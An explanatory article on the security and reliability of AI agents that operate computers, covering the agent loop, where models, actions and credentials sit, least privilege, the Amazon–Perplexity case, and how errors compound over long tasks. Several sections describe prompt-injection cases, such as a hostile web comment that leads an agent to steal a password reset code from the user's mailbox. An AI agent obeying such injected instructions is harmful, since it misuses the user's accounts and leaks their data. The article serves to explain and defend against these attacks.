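# AI assistants that operate computers: security and reliability on personal machines and cloud desktops

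## How an AI assistant operates a computer, and where it runs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, not only by answering in text. Many agents now use a computer much as a person does. They look at images of the screen, move the pointer, click, type, run programs and open websites. A user might ask one to reconcile a batch of invoices or compare electricity plans, then leave it to work alone for an hour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell such agents. OpenClaw is a free one that anyone can download and run at home.

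Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent that makes a mistake may send an email to the wrong person. If it works in accounts its user has signed in to, the email goes out under the user's name. How far the damage can spread depends on how the agent perceives and acts, and on which machine it acts on.

### The working loop

The model, the part of the agent that AI companies train, takes in text and images and produces text, including requests to click at a certain point or type a certain word. It can't act on the computer directly, so an ordinary program, which developers call the harness, carries out those requests and sends back the results.

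Anthropic's developer manual, *Computer use tool*, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more of them. The harness performs them in order and reports the outcome of each, with a new screenshot where the model requested one. The model either requests more actions or, if it judges the task finished, answers in plain text, which ends the cycle. The user doesn't need to do anything between rounds.

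Claude can perform 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, zooming in on small print, clicking in several ways, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations and waiting. Claude specifies where to click by giving the distance in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. If the harness shrinks screenshots before sending them, it has to scale those distances back up, or the click lands in the wrong place.

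OpenAI gives developers a short practice task. A made-up web page shows that order 1042 is ready, above a closed panel labelled "Show pickup details". The user wants to know the locker and the pickup code. The model requests a screenshot, which the harness takes and sends. The model finds the label in the picture and requests a left click at its position. The harness checks that the point lies on the label, then clicks. The panel opens, the next screenshot shows locker 18 and code 6249, and the model reports both.

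Much of the program in this example consists of limits. It allows only screenshots and a left click on that one label, blocks the page from contacting the internet, and stops after six calls to the model. It also checks the page directly to confirm that the panel is open before accepting the answer, because Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result.

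The model can also request several actions at once, such as a click, typing and a screenshot. This saves time, but the model gets no new view of the screen until the batch ends, and the text goes into whatever the click selected. Anthropic therefore tells developers to stop a batch at the first failure. If developers want a human to confirm important actions, it tells them to put the check before each action, because one batch can complete a whole transaction.

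### Four routes to the same result

Screenshots and clicks are the most general way to act because they work on any program made for people, but they are slow and sometimes inaccurate. A harness for web pages can instead give the model the page's text and a list of its controls. In another of OpenAI's practice tasks, the model creates a visitor badge for someone named Mira. It receives the page text and two labelled controls, a name box and a button. It refers to each control by its label instead of by screen coordinates, which it could get wrong.

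A third route is the terminal, where the agent types commands or runs code. The code can also operate the screen. The model writes a short script that clicks, types and repeats steps under stated conditions, and the harness runs it in one go. OpenAI recommends this method for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. The fourth route is a connector, a standing link that lets an agent read or change data in another service, such as email or cloud storage, by exchanging messages with that service directly instead of through its interface. In a newer variant, described in OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, a website can offer the agent ready-made functions for searching or editing, under a proposed standard called WebMCP.

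Products tend to prefer direct connections to other software over operating the screen. According to heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code*, a news report from March 2026, Claude tries connectors first and uses the screen only when none is available. Early tests show that working through the screen can cause errors. In OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the company's first computer-using agent, the agent created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, against 86% for GPT-4o, its underlying model. OpenAI traced such failures to the agent misreading long random strings on the screen when it could have copied them.

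The routes differ less in security than they seem to. Anthropic sorts an agent's tools into those that read and those that write, and says the harm from a failure depends almost entirely on what the agent can see and what it is allowed to do. Screenshots and inbox connectors are both tools that read.

### Injected instructions, credentials and boundaries

Each round of the loop adds new material to the model's context, the text and images it uses to work out the next step. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes screenshots being added this way. The same context holds the user's request and whatever a stranger wrote on a web page the agent has opened.

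This makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider places text or images in material the agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude in some circumstances obeys commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product since withdrawn, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to check the calendar and recent email and then choose a restaurant. A hostile comment on a web page leads the agent to fetch a password reset code from the mailbox and send it to an attacker's site. The attacker can do this without access to the user's computer because the agent already has that access.

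The agent in that example had credentials, which are passwords, keys, tokens and signed-in browser sessions that let their holder act as the user. After a website checks a password, it usually stores a small file called a cookie in the browser and accepts it in place of the password until the cookie expires. An agent with access to a signed-in session can therefore act as the user without learning the password.

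A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by software or hardware, that limits the files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. A virtual machine is a strong kind of sandbox: a complete computer simulated in software and separated from the machine it runs on. Anthropic's sample set-up for developers uses a container, a lighter kind that shares the core of the host's operating system. A sandbox limits what an agent can access on the machine if it follows an injected instruction, but does not stop it from following one. If the agent is signed in to a mailbox, it can still access that mailbox.

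### Where the model, the actions and the credentials are

"Runs in the cloud" can refer to an agent's model, the computer it operates or the credentials it uses, and products locate these differently. When Anthropic released its first version of computer use in 2024, it supplied the model, while the clicks happened on whatever machine the customer connected. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, by the software developer Willison (2024), describes this arrangement under the heading "You provide the computer". The credentials an agent uses may be in a third place, or in several.

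Five arrangements cover most current products.

| Arrangement | The model runs | The actions run | The credentials are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's virtual computer | in a provider's data centre | in the provider's data centre | in sessions on the remote machine |
| Employer's cloud desktop | usually in a provider's data centre | on a desktop the employer rents or runs in a data centre | on that desktop, often in work accounts |
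| User's own desktop | in a provider's data centre | on the user's everyday machine | on that machine, existing sign-ins included |
| Virtual machine on the user's computer | in a provider's data centre | partly or wholly inside the virtual machine | inside it only if someone puts them there |
| Wholly local agent | on the user's hardware | on the user's hardware | on the user's hardware |

Agents in the first two rows are hosted agents, and the rest are local agents. An agent in any row can use connectors, such as a link to a mailbox.

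ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, is a current example of the provider's virtual computer. As OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains, the agent has a browser on a separate machine in the cloud, which keeps working after the user has closed the laptop. That browser has no access to the tabs, saved passwords or sign-ins of the user's own browser. When a site requires a login, the user types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser, without showing it to the model. The session then stays on the remote machine for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, from August 2026, saw the effect: after signing in to two sites from an iPhone, the reviewer could use both from a Mac. (Signing in from the Mac had not worked at all.)

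In the second arrangement, the agent operates a cloud desktop, which many offices already have. Services such as Microsoft's Windows 365 give an employee a desktop that runs in a data centre and appears in a window on the employee's own screen. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) demonstrates the arrangement with an agent that fills in a web form. The developer's program runs the loop, OpenAI runs the model, and a Linux desktop hosted by the company Daytona carries out the clicks and typing. This is a developer's demonstration, not an office deployment, but an employer that rents the desktop can likewise choose which sites the machine may contact and which accounts exist on it.

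An agent on the user's own desktop can work with the user's programs and signed-in accounts. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three add-ons for the ChatGPT desktop app. One operates ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet. Another works in the user's regular Chrome browser, including sites where the user is already signed in. The third uses a browser built into the app, which keeps its own state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The choice of add-on therefore changes which credentials the agent can use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* notes that the company may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally.

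Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, is an example of the virtual machine on the user's computer, but only part of its work runs there. The arrangement can also differ from task to task. According to Anthropic's description of the desktop version, shell commands and any code Claude writes run inside a Linux virtual machine. The loop itself runs outside it, directly on the user's system, as do web fetching and the reading and writing of files in folders the user has connected, all under permission rules in the app. In its introductory guide to Cowork, however, Anthropic says that tasks run on its own servers and use the user's computer when they need a local file or browser. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes a further option for when Claude has no suitable connector or tool, in which it clicks and types on the user's actual screen.

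OpenClaw is a local agent. It runs on the owner's machine and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram, but it usually relies on an outside model such as Claude or GPT for its reasoning. It becomes wholly local when the owner connects it to a downloadable model running on the same hardware.

### From test release to general use

Anthropic opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024. Its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and advised starting with low-risk tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble scrolling and dragging. On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a full operating system, it completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. It completed 22.0% when allowed more steps.

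OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which worked in a remote browser hosted by OpenAI. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the agent followed the browser through screenshots and that the user could take over at any moment, notably to enter passwords and payment details. Its model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, where people score 72.4%. In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal and connectors, on which the agent could download a file with one tool and process it with another. OpenAI acknowledged that the wider set of tools raised the overall risk. ChatGPT Work has since replaced ChatGPT agent.

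The next assistants ran on people's own machines. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw, under another name, in November 2025. By early March 2026, about 247,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. It appealed to users because it had broad access to their email, calendar and files, but security researchers criticized this access early on. Also in March 2026, Anthropic added screen control to Cowork and to its programming tool, at first only on Macs.

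By autumn 2026, computer use had become a prominent feature of general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for the company's previous model. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier series that began at 14.9%. Use has lagged behind ability, and at the September launch Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that handing a computer to an AI was still not a mainstream part of most people's working lives.

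### Kinds of evidence

Some conclusions about these agents come from analyzing how they work. For example, if a remote browser has no logged-in session for the user's bank, an injected instruction cannot make the agent use one there. This reasoning can rule out an outcome if the description of the product is right, but it cannot estimate how often an outcome occurs. Descriptions also become outdated quickly. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* excluded sign-ins altogether, but by August users were signing in.

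Laboratory tests give error rates, but only for the conditions tested. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses and found 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%. However, OpenAI was testing its own product on prompts it chose, and the sample is small. If each error fell on a separate prompt, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, given sampling error. In tests with hostile content, OpenAI's outside testers worked partly with mock websites and mailboxes to avoid doing real harm, and the company acknowledges that their findings may understate the worst case.

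Records of real use cover the tasks people set in their own accounts, but they miss errors that nobody noticed, and the provider usually holds them and decides what to publish. Incident reports also come from real use, but they don't include the number of tasks that went well. A single confirmed incident shows that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but any claim about how often it happens needs a test or usage records. A lack of reported incidents proves even less. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a public entry on OpenAI's 2025 product compiled by outside researchers, lists no known incidents, which could reflect good safeguards or harms that nobody traced to the agent.

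## What changes when an agent uses the user's accounts

An agent working in a signed-in account can do whatever the user can do there, whether or not the task requires it. Computer scientists described the resulting problems long before language models existed, mostly in computers that many people shared.

### Least privilege and ambient authority

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. One is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. This limits the damage a program can do through a fault or misuse, even when nobody has foreseen what will go wrong. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have caused the damage.

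On a desktop computer, a program that the user starts can usually open any file the user can open, just by naming it. Security researchers call this ambient authority. The program has this access because it runs under the user's name, and nobody has to grant it for the specific job. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents, which often inherit the privileges of the user or machine they control. On a typical desktop, these privileges include access to browser cookies, keys for logging in to other machines, personal files and an employer's internal services.

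Ambient authority is tolerable in a text editor because the editor's developers decided in advance what it would do with files. An agent chooses its next action based on what it has just read, so nobody can list beforehand what it will do with its access. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of programming agents and concludes that the risks grow with the agent's authority. It singles out two increases in authority. When an agent starts to run commands instead of proposing them, a flaw can affect the developer's machine. When the developer stops approving each step and reviews only the finished result, a flaw can get into shared systems before anyone checks. Whether a product has this authority can depend on how someone uses it. Most of the defences the paper reviews rely on a model's judgement without reducing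 its authority.

### The confused deputy

Too much access is dangerous even in a program that works as designed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

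The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. The compiler was acting with both its own authority and the user's, and the operating system checked only that one of them allowed the write. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate access can lead it to misuse that access. Hardy's preferred remedy was for users to hand over a permission along with the file name. The compiler would then have used the user's permission to write the debugging output, and the attempt would have failed.

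An agent that follows injected instructions is also a confused deputy. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of tools that attack agents, describes prompt injection in much the same way: the outsider's text has no authority to give instructions, but an agent that follows it does the damage with its own legitimate capabilities.

An outsider has many more ways to influence an agent than the Tymshare user had to influence the compiler. The Tymshare user could do so only through a file name, and a programmer could have added a check there. A language model's context mixes the user's request with everything the agent has read. Developers can label the parts, and AI companies train models to give the user's words priority, but this is a learned tendency that no mechanism enforces. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately.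 Current language models have no equivalent separation, so any text the agent reads could act as a command.

### Booking a train from an email

Suppose a colleague's email invites the user to a meeting in York at eleven on Tuesday, and the user asks an agent to book a train. The task needs little access, much less than an agent has on the user's signed-in desktop.

| | The task needs | A signed-in desktop exposes |
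|---|---|---|
| Email | reading one message | reading, sending and deleting in the whole mailbox |
| Calendar | Tuesday's entries | every entry, with the power to change them and invite others |
| Websites | one rail company's site | every site, including those where the user is signed in, such as a bank |
| Payment | one payment, up to the price of the fare | any card saved in the browser or with a shop |
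| Files | a place to save the ticket | every document the user can open, along with stored keys and tokens |
| Screen | the booking page | whatever else is open, including private messages and notifications |

The right-hand column lists everything the agent could read, change or send with its access. The mailbox matters most, because many services let anyone who can read a user's email reset the user's password. An agent with access to the mailbox can therefore get into accounts the user isn't signed in to, as in OpenAI's example of a restaurant search that ended with a stolen reset code.

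If the email contains an outsider's instructions and the agent follows them, the damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent with the access in the left-hand column might leave the user with a ticket to the wrong city, but the outsider can have one with the access in the right-hand column search years of correspondence and send out what it finds.

An agent that works through the screen is hard to limit to the access its task requires. The essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to draft an email but not send it. An agent that can click in the mail program's window can also click the send button. The essay argues for withholding the ability to send, because an instruction not to send works only if the agent obeys it.

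However, least privilege can leave an agent without access it needs. The rail site may email a confirmation code, and then the agent needs a second message that nobody thought to include. The user may also have a discount card whose number is in some old document. People run agents on their everyday machines because everything is already there, and access that this task doesn't require may be necessary for the next.

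Huang and colleagues compared what a desktop exposes with what tasks use. They recorded an agent and a person doing the same tasks from OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work. The machine exposed more than 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, which are requests a program can make to the core of the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network. Across a range of tasks, the agent and the person used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than the machine exposed.

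The person's footprint was also small, which suggests that the excess comes from the design of desktops and was there before agents. The system-call figure is a weak guide to danger. Any browser has to read files and send data, so the quarter of calls that the tasks used includes the ones for doing so. Blocking the other three quarters would protect the operating system against some attacks but leave the mailbox as exposed as before. The file count is a better guide, although many files on any machine belong to the system and its programs and contain nothing private. Neither figure covers online accounts, which give the agent much of its reach in the train example.

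### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Listing everything an agent can reach for every task is laborious, so practitioners check for three things instead. In June 2025 the software developer Willison named them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an outsider can put instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

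In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that don't send data to anyone, such as deleting a file.

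An agent that has private data and reads untrusted content but cannot send anything out has only two parts of Willison's trifecta, yet it can still destroy or alter what it has access to. One of the applications Zhou and colleagues test is kubectl-ai, an agent that manages clusters of servers. It has to read event messages to diagnose faults, and their security policy forbids it to treat those messages as permission to change access rights. If a message led it to change those rights, it would breach the policy without any data leaving the system. Meta's rule covers this case, since changing access rights counts as its third property.

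An agent that reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, but has no access to private data, cannot leak secrets. It can still post spam or submit false reviews on an outsider's behalf. Shortly after Meta's rule appeared, Willison objected that two properties, untrustworthy input and the power to act, are enough to cause harm.

An agent that can read private data and send it to others is dangerous even without hostile content, because agents make their own mistakes. Operator, for example, sent an email to the wrong recipient. Both rules address manipulation by outsiders, so an agent can follow either one and still send a salary spreadsheet to the wrong colleague.

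The three properties are difficult to keep separate in agents that operate a computer. A mailbox has all three because it holds private letters, receives messages from strangers and can send mail. A web browser loads untrusted pages, and even the request to open a page can carry data to someone else's server. Data can also leak without reaching the internet. In another of Zhou and colleagues' scenarios, an office assistant knows contract details from a private conversation with an administrator, and the leak consists of posting them to a group chat in the same application. An agent on a signed-in desktop therefore has all three properties from the start, so Meta's rule mainly requires that it be supervised.

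### One login for two actors

Suppose the user in the train example finds two tickets on the card statement but remembers asking for one. The rail company's log may show the account, the time, the network address and the type of browser. If a local agent worked in the user's own browser, all of these match the user. A hosted agent connects from a data centre, so the network address may suggest that an agent bought the ticket, but the account name is still the user's.

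When an agent uses a user's account, the service cannot reliably tell the user's actions from the agent's. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study that mainly examined Operator, calls this attribution ambiguity. The service's log also doesn't show whether an outsider has manipulated the agent, because every action took place inside a valid session. The agent's harness can keep its own record, but that record is on the user's machine or with the agent's provider, and the service doesn't have it.

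When a service can't distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, it is harder for a bank to judge a disputed payment or for an employer to find out who deleted a shared folder. The service also can't set different rules for agents, such as lower spending limits. If a service offers separate accounts for agents, an agent using one would leave its own entries in the log.

### Amazon against Perplexity

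A service may also want to keep agents out altogether, and a dispute over this has reached a US appeals court. Perplexity AI, an AI search start-up, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Perplexity replied that users had the right to choose their own assistants and that their credentials stayed on their own machines (Sriram and Nair, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

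Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the case depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favored Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform may shut out a third party even when users have willingly shared their logins with it. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop temporarily. The appeals court put that order on hold within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

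On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The Comet browser runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon. Its Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user accesses Amazon's computers with its help. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Judge Eric Tung said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. At the hearing in June, he had suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters.

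The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, and the case went back to the lower court. The reasoning also depends on where Comet runs. With a hosted agent, the provider's machine requests the pages, so a court could reach a different conclusion. The court decided only who accesses a computer under hacking law, which does not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon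 blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before, showing a notice that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that credentials go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Websites normally turn away automated visitors by listing their names in a file called robots.txt, but *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that Muse gave Amazon no name to list. Amazon's notice still appeared to people who sent Muse to shop there, so a large retailer can evidently recognize at least some agents that don't identify themselves, though a small rail company may not be able to.

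### From possible harm to frequency

An agent's access limits how much damage it can do in the user's accounts. How often a train booking goes wrong depends on how many emails contain hostile instructions, how often the model obeys them (which laboratories can measure), how often it makes mistakes on its own, and what the mail service and the bank let through. An agent confined to a single rail site could therefore get more bookings wrong than one with access to a whole desktop.

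## Why small errors add up over long tasks

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In the simplest estimate, the task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with the same probability p regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong step makes the task fail. The chance of success is then pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, which means making a tenth as many mistakes.

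| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Under the formula, a task succeeds only if every step is correct. An agent that reconciles each invoice correctly 99% of the time will get a whole batch of 100 right in only 37% of attempts, but on average it still gets 99 invoices right. The formula is a better guide when each step depends on the one before, as when an agent finds a price, enters it in a spreadsheet and then places an order based on the total.

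### A half-life for agents

Steps are awkward to count, because one agent may fill in a form with twenty clicks while another uses one script. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could split them up.

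Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule explained METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. The rule is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. Because this chance, called the hazard rate, is constant, the 50% time horizon works like a radioactive half-life. If the horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

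By the same rule, the horizon for any other success rate q is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent that succeeds half the time on 8-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes.

### METR's latest horizons and the fit of the model

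Horizons have grown quickly since Ord wrote. The best model at that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

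On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies partly on The Information. Most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, which matters for the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change how fast they double.

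The assumption of a constant hazard rate has held up less well than the trend. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 0.25 of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), or 0.18 of the 50% horizon. Success therefore falls off earlier than the half-life model predicts, and then more slowly. Ord reversed his view this year, saying that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate instead falls as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

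Zhao also cites curves that Hamilton fitted in 2026, in which a shape parameter of 1 means a constant hazard rate and a lower value means a falling one. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9. If the 50% horizon stays the same, a falling hazard rate means more failures on short tasks. With Hamilton's values, an agent with an 8-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of between 1.2 and 2.3 hours instead of 2.6. Its 99% horizon would drop from 7 minutes to between about 25 seconds and 4 minutes. All of these 99% figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

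Everyday work may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to METR's use of tasks with answers a computer can check, whereas real work is messier. Some of the gap could also arise because staff may give agents tasks that nobody could complete as described.

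### Easy and hard tasks in one average

A falling hazard rate in METR's data doesn't necessarily mean that any agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are so easy that it never makes a mistake, and the other half carry a 2% risk of error at every step. Average reliability at the first step is 99%, so the simple formula gives a 37% success rate over 100 steps. But the agent completes all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 57%. Nearly nine in ten of the runs still error-free after 100 steps are on easy tasks. The average risk per step among those runs is therefore about 0.2%, down from 1% at the start, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed.

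Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's results are consistent with it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a user, a 50% success rate may therefore mostly mean that the agent can do some tasks and not others, and less that it has an even chance of success on each attempt.

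Zhao proves that a horizon curve as shallow as GPT-5's is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If every task had its own constant hazard rate, four attempts at a task would all succeed as often as one attempt at an equally demanding task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary one. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Making a task four times as long therefore seems to lower the success rate more than requiring four successes in a row. The hazard rate may rise during a task, the opposite of what the horizon curves alone seem to show, or longer tasks may be harder from the start.

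The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. By contrast, under a constant hazard rate, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute tasks.

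### Steps that depend on one another

The simple formula also assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Zhao tested this with an arithmetic task in which an AI model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, then calculated a chain of values, each from the one before. The task had a short version and a 48-step version, and the first 24 steps were identical in both. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each version of 100 problems eight times. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap between versions with 48 and 96 steps.

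Most of the loss on the first model, and about half on the second, came from the longer lists in the request. Asking the first model for more steps made little difference if the lists stayed the same length. This is relevant to agents that operate a computer because their context grows with every screenshot. However, a chain of sums in two small models is very different from office work. Other research from 2026 that Zhao cites found a similar effect in tasks with unrelated parts. Li and colleagues reported that models became less accurate on each part when they had to do several together, and Chen and colleagues reported that the number of parts mattered more than context length.

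The hazard rate also rose within the long version. In the first experiment, the share of attempts with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher if the hazard rate in the second 24 steps had been the same as in the first 24. Earlier mistakes can't explain the rise, because Zhao counted each attempt only up to its first error.

Early mistakes can still make later ones more likely. An agent that misreads a date in an email will search for the wrong trains, and the mistake stays in its context for the rest of the task. The later errors add to what must be repaired, but they don't change pⁿ, which already treats the task as failed at the first error. METR scores only the finished task, so its data can't show how often early mistakes lead to later ones. Experiments that score every step can, and Zhao cites Sinha and colleagues (2026) as an example.

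### Repair and checkpoints

The formula's biggest omission is that agents can correct their own errors. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 82%.

In 2025 Ord took the good fit of the half-life model as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts. They completed about half of METR's tasks at the 90-minute mark, so a constant hazard rate would mean about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, but that is the figure for 6 hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that the data mix people of different ability, which flattens the curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks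 does.

Developers can also make repair a planned part of the task by adding checkpoints. They can divide a task of 100 steps into ten blocks, test the result of each, and have the agent redo any block that fails. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a block of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time. With a perfect test and one fresh attempt at each failed block, the success rate per block rises to 99%, and the whole task succeeds 91% of the time.

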